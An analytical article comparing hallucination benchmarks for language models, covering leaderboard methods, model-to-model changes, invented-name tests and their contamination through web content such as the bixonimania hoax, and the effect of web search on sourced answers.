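R1-0528 has the highest hallucination rate of the nine models by HHEM and the lowest by FaithJudge. If it mostly adds true details, as Vectara suspected of the original R1, FaithJudge's tolerance of benign additions could explain much of the change, though the model might also be better suited to the other tasks. With only 511 responses per model, its two-point lead over GPT-4.1 could be due to chance, but it is much harder to explain the disappearance of an almost fourfold gap that way.

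FaithJudge's rates also depend on which model is the judge. Of the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini flagged 52, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 31, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71. These counts give rates from 6% to 14%, although the three judges ranked the three models they compared in nearly the same order. Upgrading the judge, as the researchers plan to do, would create another version break.

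Vectara nevertheless kept HHEM for its new articles. FaithJudge needs human annotations for every article, which would be expensive for more than 7,700 of them. According to Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, the leaderboard runs on the commercial version of HHEM, which may be more accurate than the free one that the researchers tested. The published agreement figures therefore don't establish how accurate the current leaderboard is, especially on articles far longer than those in FaithBench.

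Vectara also has a financial interest in the results because it sells hallucination detection and correction, and it recommended both products at the end of its announcement of the new leaderboard. Its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth in the August 2025 table. Higher hallucination rates make the company's products look more necessary, and outsiders cannot rerun the current test because the articles are private, though this also makes it harder for developers to train models for the test. There is no sign that Vectara adjusted the results in its favor, and it helped publish the evidence of HHEM's weaknesses. Still, if a ranking matters to a buyer, it is worth checking with another detector and some of the buyer's own documents.

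### Faithful summaries and unknown names

Vectara argues that summarization is a good guide to how truthful models are overall. It considers lists of known facts a poor alternative, because testers cannot see what a model learned in training and most models recall well-known facts easily. Vectara's results are relevant to search tools and other systems that give a model documents to work from, but much less so to what a model does when it has no document and doesn't recognize a name.

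A summary hardly tests that situation, because the article supplies the name and the facts. A model that could perfectly summarize an article about an invented bookstore might still make up an address and an owner if later given only the store's name. Very short articles come closest to testing this, because a model may fill in missing details, as PaLM's chat version did with Veeru Devgan. But Devgan is a real person, and the detector would have flagged the additions whether or not they were true.

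The leaderboard also gives no credit for admitting ignorance, because Vectara treats a justified reply that a text is insufficient like any other refusal.

Google's small Gemma 3 4B hallucinated in 3.7% of its summaries in August 2025, slightly less often than Claude 4.1 Opus, at 4.2%. On AA-Omniscience, though, Gemma's AA hallucination rate was 99%, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. Gemma stayed close to a short article about as well as a much larger model, but it almost never declined to answer a question when it didn't know the answer.

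## The same model families across different leaderboards

A company's newer model usually answers more AA-Omniscience questions correctly than its predecessor and gets a higher net score, but its AA hallucination rate is higher more often than it is lower.

The table shows the change at each step, in percentage points (or points of net score). Most of the AA-Omniscience figures come from the detailed results Jackson and colleagues published in March 2026, and many of the net scores are calculated from the other two columns. Each comparison uses the same questions and, judging by the dates, the same grader. The table skips the step from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 because Artificial Analysis changed the grader between the March results and Gemini 4's release. The summary hallucination rates all come from Vectara's August 2025 table, before Vectara switched to harder articles. A dash marks a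 missing figure.

| Step | AA-Omniscience version | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Net score | Summary hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → 3 Pro | 1, March | +17 | +4 | +30 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 1, March | −1 | −41 | +17 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon → 4 Carbon | 1.1, October | +10 | +7 | +8 | – |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.1 | 1, March | +1 | +20 | −14 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 (high) | 1, March | +16 | +2 | +28 | −0.6 |
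| o3-mini → o4-mini (high) | 1, March | +4 | +1 | +6 | +4.3 |
| o1 → o3 | 1, March | +4 | +18 | −5 | – |
| o3 → GPT-5 (high) | 1, March | +2 | −5 | +7 | – |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 (high) | 1, March | −3 | −31 | +14 | – |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 (reasoning off) | 1, March | 0 | −29 | +21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 (high) → GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 1, March | +6 | +28 | −7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 1, March and April | +13 | +6 | +21 | – |
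| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 1, July | small rise | rise | small rise | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra (max) | 1, September | +4 | −41 | +22 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 1, March | −6 | −10 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 (reasoning) | 1, March | +10 | +19 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 (reasoning) | 1, March | +8 | −1 | +12 | – |
| Claude Opus 4 → 4.1 | – | – | – | – | −0.6 |
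| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 (reasoning) | 1, March | +1 | +2 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.7 (max) | 1, March and April | – | – | +12 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Opus 5 | 1, summer | at least +8 | +14 | +7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 → 5.1 (max) | 1, September | +2 | +9 | 0 | – |
| Grok 3 → Grok 4 | 1, March | +13 | −20 | +36 | – |
| Grok 4 → Grok 4.20 | 1, March and April | −6 or lower | −42 | – | – |
| Grok 4.20 → Grok 4.3 | 1, April | +8 | +8 | +2 to +5 | – |

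Accuracy rose in 18 of the 23 comparisons that include it. Net score rose in 16 of 23 and fell in three, while the AA hallucination rate rose in 14 of 23. These results are not independent, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each appear twice as the newer model.

Opus 5 is a typical case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that its net score was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, and that its AA hallucination rate was 14 points higher because it answers more often when uncertain. Both scores could rise by that much only if accuracy also rose by at least 8 points.

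### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The fall in the AA hallucination rate between these two models is often given as 88% to 50%. The 88%, which appears in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, is an early score for Gemini 3 Pro. By March 2026 the leaderboard had 90.9% for the same model and 49.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those two figures make the better pair. The March percentages are precise enough to recover the number of replies of each kind:

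| Replies to 6,000 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,354 | 3,315 | −39 |
| Wrong | 2,406 | 1,339 | −1,067 |
| Partly correct or abstained | 240 | 1,346 | +1,106 |

If the AA hallucination rate had stayed at 90.9%, the slight loss of accuracy would have raised the wrong-answer share from 40.1% to 40.7%. The wrong-answer share instead fell to 22.3%, so greater knowledge explains none of the improvement, and nearly all of it must come from abstention. A few of the extra 1,106 replies may have been partly correct answers rather than abstentions, but such answers are rare. Published figures for Claude Fable 5.1 imply that it gave partly correct answers to only about 2% of the questions.

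Gemini 3.1 Pro lost one correct answer for every 27 wrong ones it avoided. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a small model that learned to abstain more lost almost as many correct answers as wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been unusually good at identifying its own bad guesses, or it may have learned enough new facts to replace the lucky guesses it no longer made. We would need the individual replies to tell these explanations apart.

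The new caution also may not extend beyond this test. When Epoch AI gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the SimpleQA Verified questions without any advice about guessing, the model declined to answer only 2% of them. Those questions are different and probably easier for it, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model abstains mainly when the prompt encourages it to, as the AA-Omniscience prompt does.

### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.3

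Grok 4.3 is harder to judge because it answered more questions correctly but also guessed more. Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) reported that its accuracy was 8 points higher than that of the second version of Grok 4.20, and its non-hallucination rate (100% minus the AA hallucination rate) was 8 points lower. Jackson and colleagues listed that version of Grok 4.20 with an AA hallucination rate of 17%, so Grok 4.3's rate was about 25%.

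Judging whether this was an overall improvement requires Grok 4.20's accuracy, which the leaderboard's April highlights did not include. They listed GPT-5.5 third on net score, with 20, so Grok 4.20 scored no higher than that. Given its AA hallucination rate of 17%, its accuracy was at most about 32%.

Suppose Grok 4.20's accuracy was 30%. It would then have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly (17% of the remaining 70%), and Grok 4.3 about 15.5% (25% of the remaining 62%). For every 100 questions, Grok 4.3 would have given eight more correct answers and three to four more wrong ones, raising the net score from about 18 to 22. The net score also rises, by 2 to 5 points, for any other starting accuracy up to 32%. At 30%, Grok 4.3 is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

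Most of the rise in the AA hallucination rate came from Grok 4.3 guessing on questions where Grok 4.20 abstained, unless Grok 4.3 missed many questions that Grok 4.20 had answered correctly. The rate can also rise because different questions are left once correct answers are removed, as in the earlier example of the bold model, but this effect is too small to explain the rise here. Even if Grok 4.20 had abstained on every question that Grok 4.3 newly got right, removing those questions would have raised the rate only from 17% to about 19%.

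Grok 4.3 partly reversed the change from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20. When the first version of Grok 4.20 came out, The Decoder singled out its factual reliability, citing a record non-hallucination rate of 78%. Grok 4's rate was only 36%, but it answered 41% of the questions correctly. The same reasoning from the April ranking implies that Grok 4.20 answered at most 35% correctly, so xAI's most cautious model so far was less accurate than Grok 4.

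### Where the tests agree

Closed-book tests show similar changes in net score between successive models. From o1 to o3, net score fell by about five points on each of SimpleQA, OpenAI's internal PersonQA and AA-Omniscience. OpenAI ran the first two tests and Artificial Analysis ran the third, so o3's extra guessing is unlikely to have been caused by one particular question set.

The next step, from o3 to GPT-5, raised net score by about seven points on both SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, three points on SimpleQA Verified, and roughly nine on the closed-book part of Google's FACTS leaderboard. Accuracy changed less consistently: GPT-5 was slightly ahead of o3 on SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience and slightly behind on the other two. Net score and accuracy differ here mostly because GPT-5 attempted a smaller share of the questions.

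### Where they conflict

Measures on a single leaderboard can also conflict because they have different denominators. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the AA hallucination rate rose from 87% to 91%, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 53% to 40%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro had far fewer of these, but it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on a slightly larger share of them.

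The answer rate alone can also change the AA hallucination rate substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 all had net scores within half a point of zero, meaning that about half of each model's attempted answers were wrong. But Sonnet 4 answered less often, with 22% of its replies correct and 22% wrong, compared with 32% and 32% for Sonnet 4.5. Across the three generations, the AA hallucination rate went from 39% to 29% and then to 47%, so someone following only that rate would have seen a clear improvement and then a bad relapse.

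The reasoning setting can change whether the hallucination rate rises or falls from one model version to the next. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the AA hallucination rate fell by 29 points with reasoning off but rose by 28 at each model's highest setting in the March results.

The conflicts with Vectara's leaderboard arise because its task is summarizing an article, not recalling facts. With both models at high reasoning, o4-mini's net score on AA-Omniscience was six points higher than o3-mini's, but its summary hallucination rate was 5.1%, compared with 0.8% for o3-mini. That is 42 bad summaries out of 831, compared with about seven. Recalling slightly more facts evidently did not help o4-mini stay close to an article. GPT-4.1 scored worse than GPT-4o on both leaderboards, but the difference on Vectara's was only about four summaries, and GPT-4.1 scored better with Vectara's second grader, FaithJudge.

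### How closely the rankings match

Thirteen models, one setting each, have both a summary hallucination rate in Vectara's August 2025 table and a score in the March 2026 AA-Omniscience results:

| Model | Summary hallucination rate | AA hallucination rate | Accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 87% | 24% | −43 |
| o3-mini (high) | 0.8% | 79% | 21% | −41 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1.4% | 82% | 41% | −8 |
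| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.5% | 59% | 24% | −22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.0% | 80% | 24% | −36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.7% | 99% | 8% | −83 |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 3.9% | 89% | 25% | −41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 85% | 18% | −52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning off) | 4.4% | 52% | 28% | −9 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | 64% | 41% | 4 |
| o4-mini (high) | 5.1% | 80% | 25% | −36 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 7.7% | 84% | 31% | −27 |
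| DeepSeek R1 | 14.3% | 90% | 31% | −31 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With the models ranked from best to worst on each measure, the summary hallucination rate has a correlation of 0.10 with the AA hallucination rate, −0.27 with net score, and −0.48 with accuracy. Models with higher accuracy therefore tended to write less faithful summaries.

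With only 13 models, a correlation would have to be stronger than about ±0.56 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these is. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because five of the models are from OpenAI and three are from DeepSeek. A moderate relationship between the two leaderboards is therefore possible, but a close one is unlikely, so a buyer can't use either ranking as a substitute for the other.

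### Whether newer models hallucinate less

The most recent step in the table for each family is a fair test of the general claim, which fails in three of the four families. The AA hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11% between Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, from 64% to 73% between Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and from 17% to 25% between Grok 4.20 and 4.3. The share of all questions answered wrongly also rose in all three. Only GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor by both measures. Some of these models already have successors, such as Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.6, so the next step could change the count.

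Claude's increase may not reflect a change in the main model. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, and Opus 4.8's AA hallucination rate was only about 36%. Fable 5.1 also has a fallback model, and a change in the fallback arrangement could by itself explain the rise in the wrong-answer share, which was less than two points. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Fable 5.1 was more accurate but guessed more often, so its net score stayed level.

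Whether the hallucination rate of GPT models has fallen depends on the starting point. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) announced that Astra hallucinated half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, with a rate of 51% instead of 92%. The share of wrong answers also halved, from about 38% to 19%. But GPT-5.1 had already had a hallucination rate of 51%. The rate then rose to 80% for GPT-5.2 and about 86% for GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its peers but declined to answer less often. The rate rose again with Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026). Astra's hallucination rate is therefore roughly the same as GPT-5.1's, although Astra answers 63% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.1 answered 38%.

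Over longer periods, the families differ. The AA hallucination rate fell from 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 85% for Grok 3 to about 25% for Grok 4.3. Among Claude models, it rose from 39% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 73% for Fable 5.1, though those two models belong to different product lines and had different graders. Despite its higher rate, Fable 5.1 was wrong on a smaller share of all questions, 24% compared with 28%, because it answered many more correctly. On closed-book questions, however, a newer model usually has a better balance of correct and wrong answers than its predecessor. The balance was clearly worse in only three of the 23 comparisons, all of them between OpenAI models.

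## Questions about invented names, and how those names leak into training data

Newer models usually have a better balance of right and wrong answers about real things, but that doesn't show how they respond to questions about things that don't exist. Asking about invented people, species, drugs or research papers tests this directly. Such tests are hard to maintain, though, because models can learn the invented names once they are public.

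### How HalluLens invents its names

Bang and colleagues built two sets of invented names for their HalluLens test. For the first, they took a database of more than 145,000 species and other biological groups, and a list of 250,000 medicines, and swapped words between real names to make new ones such as *Penapis lusitanica*. They checked the new names against the same sources and generated 2,000 each for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines.

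For the second set, language models generated names of businesses, events and product brands. A model often recognizes its own made-up names as fake, so two models proposed names and a third combined them. The models used were Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo. The researchers then searched for the names on Brave to check that nothing real already used them. This gave 1,950 names in three batches. Neither set includes invented people or research papers.

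The requests used ten wordings that all implied the thing was real, such as "Can you describe the printer from the JetPrintIMIO brand?" Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each reply treated the thing as real, and agreed with human judges about 95% of the time. The table covers nine of the 13 models and gives the share of invented names that each treated as real. The last two columns show how often each model declined to answer when the subject did exist.

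| Model | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined short questions about real facts | Declined longer requests about real topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% | 16% | 1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% | 7% |
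| Gemma 2 27B | 61% | 21% | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% | 1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 91% | 76% | 1% | 0% |

Every model accepted more of the invented species and medicines than of the invented businesses, events and products. (Bang and colleagues reverse this in their text, but their table is clear.) One likely reason is that each part of a mixed name comes from something real, so the model has real associations to build on. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the names in the first set and 19% in the second, so a false acceptance rate means little unless the reader knows how the tester made up the names. The order of the models is more stable. In 62 of the 78 possible pairs, the same model did better on both sets.

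The scoring is also all or nothing, so a short, hedged answer that accepts an invented name counts as a failure, just as a page of made-up detail does. Claude models often treated invented plants and bacteria as real, but hedged more than other models did. One reply described "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all the model could confidently provide.

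Llama 3.3 70B answered more of the short questions correctly than the older Llama 3.1 70B, but it also accepted far more invented names. Its additional correct answers may reflect more knowledge or luckier guesses, while its handling of invented names suggests that it is more prone to fabrication.

It is less clear whether Llama 3.3 had become worse at telling real things from invented ones, because it was more willing to answer everything. One rough measure is the share of real questions a model attempts minus the share of invented names it accepts, averaged over the two sets. The newer model scores 39 points to the older one's 24 with the short questions, but 59 to the older one's 63 with the longer requests. The result therefore depends on which real questions one uses, and neither type is ideal. The short ones ask for particular facts, and a model that knows a song may not know who played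 flute on it. The longer requests resemble the ones about invented things, but Bang and colleagues left out the most obscure topics.

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest rates. Most of the researchers worked at Meta, which makes Llama, and a Llama model was the judge. These ties are no reason to dismiss a gap as large as 2% to 76%. But if the judge disagrees with people about 5% of the time, the difference between 2% and 7% is within its margin of error.

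All 13 models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would do. But Meta has published the code, so outsiders could run the test on current models.

### How a published name stops working

The HalluLens paper has been public since April 2025, and one of its examples is Storyhouse, an invented Hong Kong bookstore. A model trained after that date may have learned from the paper that the store doesn't exist. If it answers correctly, it will appear to hallucinate less than its predecessor, even if it is just as likely to treat other unfamiliar names as real. A chatbot with web search can find the paper while answering, even if it wasn't trained on it.

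Models can also seem to have got worse. If other websites mention the bookstore without saying it is invented, models trained on those pages may describe it confidently. Or someone might open a bookstore called Storyhouse in Hong Kong, and the test would then mark true descriptions as fabrications.

### Bixonimania, from blog post to retraction

The invented disease "bixonimania" went through several of these stages in about two years. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made it up to show students how information gets into language models. The disease supposedly causes sore eyes and discolored eyelids in people who spend too long in front of screens.

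The first blog post about the invented disease appeared on March 16, 2024. Da Costa's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn't Exist* reports that Microsoft's Copilot was describing the disease by April 13. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes Copilot as calling it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Also in April, Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

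Osmanovic Thunström's team then posted two fake studies on a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review, on April 26 and May 6. She described the clues that they were fake in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the text stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

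In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes, in a peer-reviewed journal. Their discussion called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said research on the mechanism was underway. Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared one model's replies with and without the article.

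By March 2026 the replies were inconsistent. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, reports that ChatGPT called bixonimania probably made up, then described it as real a few days later. On March 30 the journal's editor withdrew the study of dark circles. *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to three irrelevant references, one of them to "a fictitious disease", and notes that the study's authors disagree with it. A week later a news article in *Nature* publicized the experiment, and several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. The preprint server has taken down both fake studies, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page that identifies it as an invention.

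Osmanovic Thunström attributes the early replies mainly to training data, especially Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. The dates make search more likely. If da Costa's date is right, Copilot described the disease four weeks after the first blog post and almost two weeks before the first fake study. Four weeks is very little time for a blog post to enter an archive, then a training run, then a finished product. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine and could have looked the name up. The same model without search might not have recognized it. By 2026, models could have picked up the name through either training or search.

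Whether the question named the disease also mattered. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. A test that supplies the name, as HalluLens does, would have recorded a failure much sooner.

If a leaderboard had included bixonimania in a fixed list of invented names at the start of 2024, Copilot would have failed that item in April 2024, ChatGPT would have both passed and failed it within days in March 2026, and most chatbots would probably pass it now. On a chart, this might look like a decline in honesty followed by a recovery, although only the web's content about one word had changed. A reply that repeats the fake studies is false, but it isn't a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' definition if the studies were in the model's training data.

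It can happen much faster. In early February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, posted an article on his personal website that ranked him first among tech journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. By February 25 xAI's Grok had apparently called the article deliberately fake and listed the AI products that had repeated it, according to a reply pasted into an anonymous comment under Schneier (2026), *Poisoning AI Training Data*. One pasted reply is weak evidence about Grok in general, but it suggests that the chatbot had found news about the hoax rather than noticed that the contest was implausible.

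### Ordinary leaks of questions and answers

When an ordinary test question leaks into training data with its answer, the model's accuracy normally rises because it can recall the answer, which is still true. Bang and colleagues conclude that this has already happened to TruthfulQA, an older test based on common misconceptions, and that the test no longer separates models well. With an invented name, any page that uses the name can change the result in either direction, even if the test itself never leaks.

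A tester can look for ordinary leaks by publishing some of the questions, keeping the rest private and comparing the scores. Artificial Analysis did this when it launched AA-Omniscience v1.1 in October 2026. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones. Models in general therefore had no large advantage on the public questions.

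The average difference and the correlation don't rule out a leak that helped only one developer. If one model had gained 10 points on the public questions, the average difference across 86 models would have moved by only about 0.1 points. The correlation would barely have changed either, because the models' scores vary so widely. If their standard deviation was 30 points, for instance, a correlation of 0.991 would be compatible with a typical gap of about four points between a model's public and private scores. Plotting each model separately, as Artificial Analysis does, is therefore more useful than either summary figure.

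Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version, so the public questions in this comparison were presumably different. If those were newly released, few of the 86 models could have trained on them. In that case, the close match mainly shows that the public questions are about as difficult as the private ones, and we still don't know whether the original 600 had leaked. If a model released next year does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, a leak will be the most likely explanation.

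None of this applies to invented names, since both halves of AA-Omniscience ask only about real things. Even if Artificial Analysis added invented names to both halves, comparing average scores could miss a leak. Suppose a model had learned from the web that 50 of 500 published names were fake, and had come to treat another 50 as real. The two effects could cancel out, leaving the model with the same score as on the private names even though a fifth of the published names no longer worked as tests. The tester would have to read the replies for signs that the model had seen a name before, such as a mention of the test.

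### What the remedies cost

Bang and colleagues' main remedy is to generate new names for each evaluation, so that developers can't train on them beforehand. But two testers will never give quite the same test, which makes results harder to reproduce. This effect is small for a large set of names. With 1,950 names and a false acceptance rate of 15%, the choice of names gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, and Bang and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed consistent across their batches.

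Replacing the names causes more trouble for anyone following a trend. Names written by a 2026 model may be more convincing than those written by Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, so a new model could accept more of them even if it is no more likely than an old one to accept equally convincing names. A tester could rerun the old models on the new names, or make names by swapping words between real ones, as in the first HalluLens set. The swapping method doesn't rely on a language model.

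Newly invented names also need checking, and a search can miss earlier uses. Germain's website gets little traffic, yet chatbots picked up its claim within a day. The fake bixonimania studies are no longer on the preprint server, but a model trained while they were there may still have learned from them, so a name that is missing from today's web can still be in a model's training data. A mixed species name could also belong by chance to a real organism that the database lacks, because biologists have described far more species than its 145,000 records. A person could look up each name in several places, but doing this for 8,000 names would take a lot of work. The tester would also have to repeat the checks before each run, in case someone had started using one of the names.

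Keeping the names private slows leaks and lets a tester reuse the same set, which is better for comparing generations. But outsiders then have to trust that the names are unused and that the judging is fair. The names also aren't fully private, because testing a model through its company's own service sends them to that company. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set after retiring it. Readers could then check past results, and the tester could run later models on both the retired names and new ones made in the same way. A gap between the two results would be a sign of contamination.

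Keeping the invented names secret doesn't stop a model from scoring well by refusing every question. Llama 3.1 8B had the second-lowest false acceptance rate on both HalluLens sets, but it also declined 83% of the short questions about real facts. A good test would therefore mix invented names with real ones that look equally unfamiliar, and ask about both in the same words.

Choosing those real names is probably the hardest part. Famous names don't work as controls, because a model could recognize them and refuse everything else. With very obscure names, "I don't know" may be an accurate reply. Bang and colleagues found that Llama and Claude models declined to answer more often when a question came from an obscure Wikipedia page, and some of those refusals were probably justified. The tester would first have to find out which obscure things each model can describe correctly, perhaps with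 a prompt that encourages guessing, like the one Epoch AI uses for SimpleQA Verified. The grader would also have to check whether descriptions of the real things were true, whereas for invented things it only has to check whether the model gave a description.

Even rough controls can reveal a misleading score if they cover the same subjects as the invented names. Gemma 2 models refused to describe the invented medicines, but they also refuse to give information about real ones. If the 27B version accepted none of the invented medicines, it accepted about 81% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria, compared with the overall rate of 61% in the table.

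## Chatbots with web search compared with models reached through an API

A chatbot with web search can look up an unfamiliar name, while the same model without search can only identify it as unfamiliar. For most of the leaderboards described so far, testers leave search off. They send each question through an API (application programming interface), which developers use to build a model into their own software, and grade the reply. Most people instead use a finished product, such as ChatGPT or the Gemini app, which can give a different answer even with the same model inside.

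### What a product adds to the model

Web search lets a chatbot find facts that its model never learned, but it is only one of several differences. A chatbot's model also receives hidden instructions before the user's first message, such as what tone to use, when to search and which subjects to avoid. A developer using the API can write different instructions or none. Even a short instruction can have a large effect, as Epoch AI found when it told models that guessing carried no penalty.

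Many chatbots also draw on a user's earlier conversations. If a tester has spent weeks using one account to ask about invented diseases, the chatbot may use those conversations in its next answer.

Some products send certain questions to a different model. Anthropic's software screened each prompt to Claude Fable 5 for topics in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. A weaker model answered the flagged prompts, or the system refused them, so the same question could count as an answer in one test and an abstention in another. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. The company's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have attributed them all to Fable 5.

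Companies also update products without renaming them. An API often lets a tester choose a dated snapshot, but app users get whatever version the company is running that day. OpenAI's October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model, for instance, made it slightly worse on SimpleQA.

Comparing an old model's API score with a new product's score mixes all these differences with any change in the model itself. Separating them requires changing one thing at a time, and researchers have done this on a large scale only for search.

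### HalluHard with search on and off

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with and without web search on questions that need detailed, sourced answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions. Of these, 200 are about coding, and 250 each are about legal cases, medical guidelines and research. One coding question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol, and a model that can name only three real ones may invent the rest. Another model then acts as the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources.

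To save money, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three fields and all 200 in coding. A grader takes up to five claims from each reply, finds the source cited for each one and reads it. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. In coding, the grader judges the whole reply, which fails if it contains a package, import or function call that doesn't exist.

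| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 without search | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking without search | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. It helped most in research and medicine, where an answer often depends on one particular document. Search seemed to make Opus 4.5 slightly worse in coding and GPT-5.2 slightly worse in law, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rate in law changed more when the researchers varied only its reasoning effort, from 28.8% at low effort to 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

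The same results show how comparing an API score with a product's score can mislead. Without search, the older GPT-5 thinking had an average hallucination rate of 64.8%. Comparing that with GPT-5.2's 38.2% with search suggests an improvement of 26.6 percentage points, but only 11 of those points came from the newer model and the other 15.6 from turning on search. Even this comparison leaves out most of what a product adds, because Fan and colleagues used the companies' search tools through the API.

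With search on, the models were better at citing real references than at reporting them correctly, so a working link is weak evidence that a chatbot's statement is true. In the research field, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7% for Opus 4.5. Subtracting these shares from the overall hallucination rates gives the share of claims that cited a correct source but misreported it. Such claims made up about 49% of GPT-5.2's correctly referenced claims and 24% of Opus 4.5's with search, compared with 66% and 74% without it.

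Fan and colleagues suggest that the problem is partly that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedic pages more often, while GPT cited more research papers. If the PDF explanation is right, some of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from choosing sources that are easier to read, which is useful but different from reading a difficult paper more accurately.

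The denominator of these rates contains only claims that come with a reference, so a model is not penalized for making fewer of them, and the average mixes rates per claim with rates per reply. The grader agreed with people on 97% of references and 88% of judgments about content, but that check covered only about 120 claims, all in the research field. The grader also relies on web search, so it may confirm claims from pages that a search brings up more easily than claims a model correctly recalled from an obscure source. That could exaggerate the benefit of search, though probably not enough to explain a fall from 84% to 30%.

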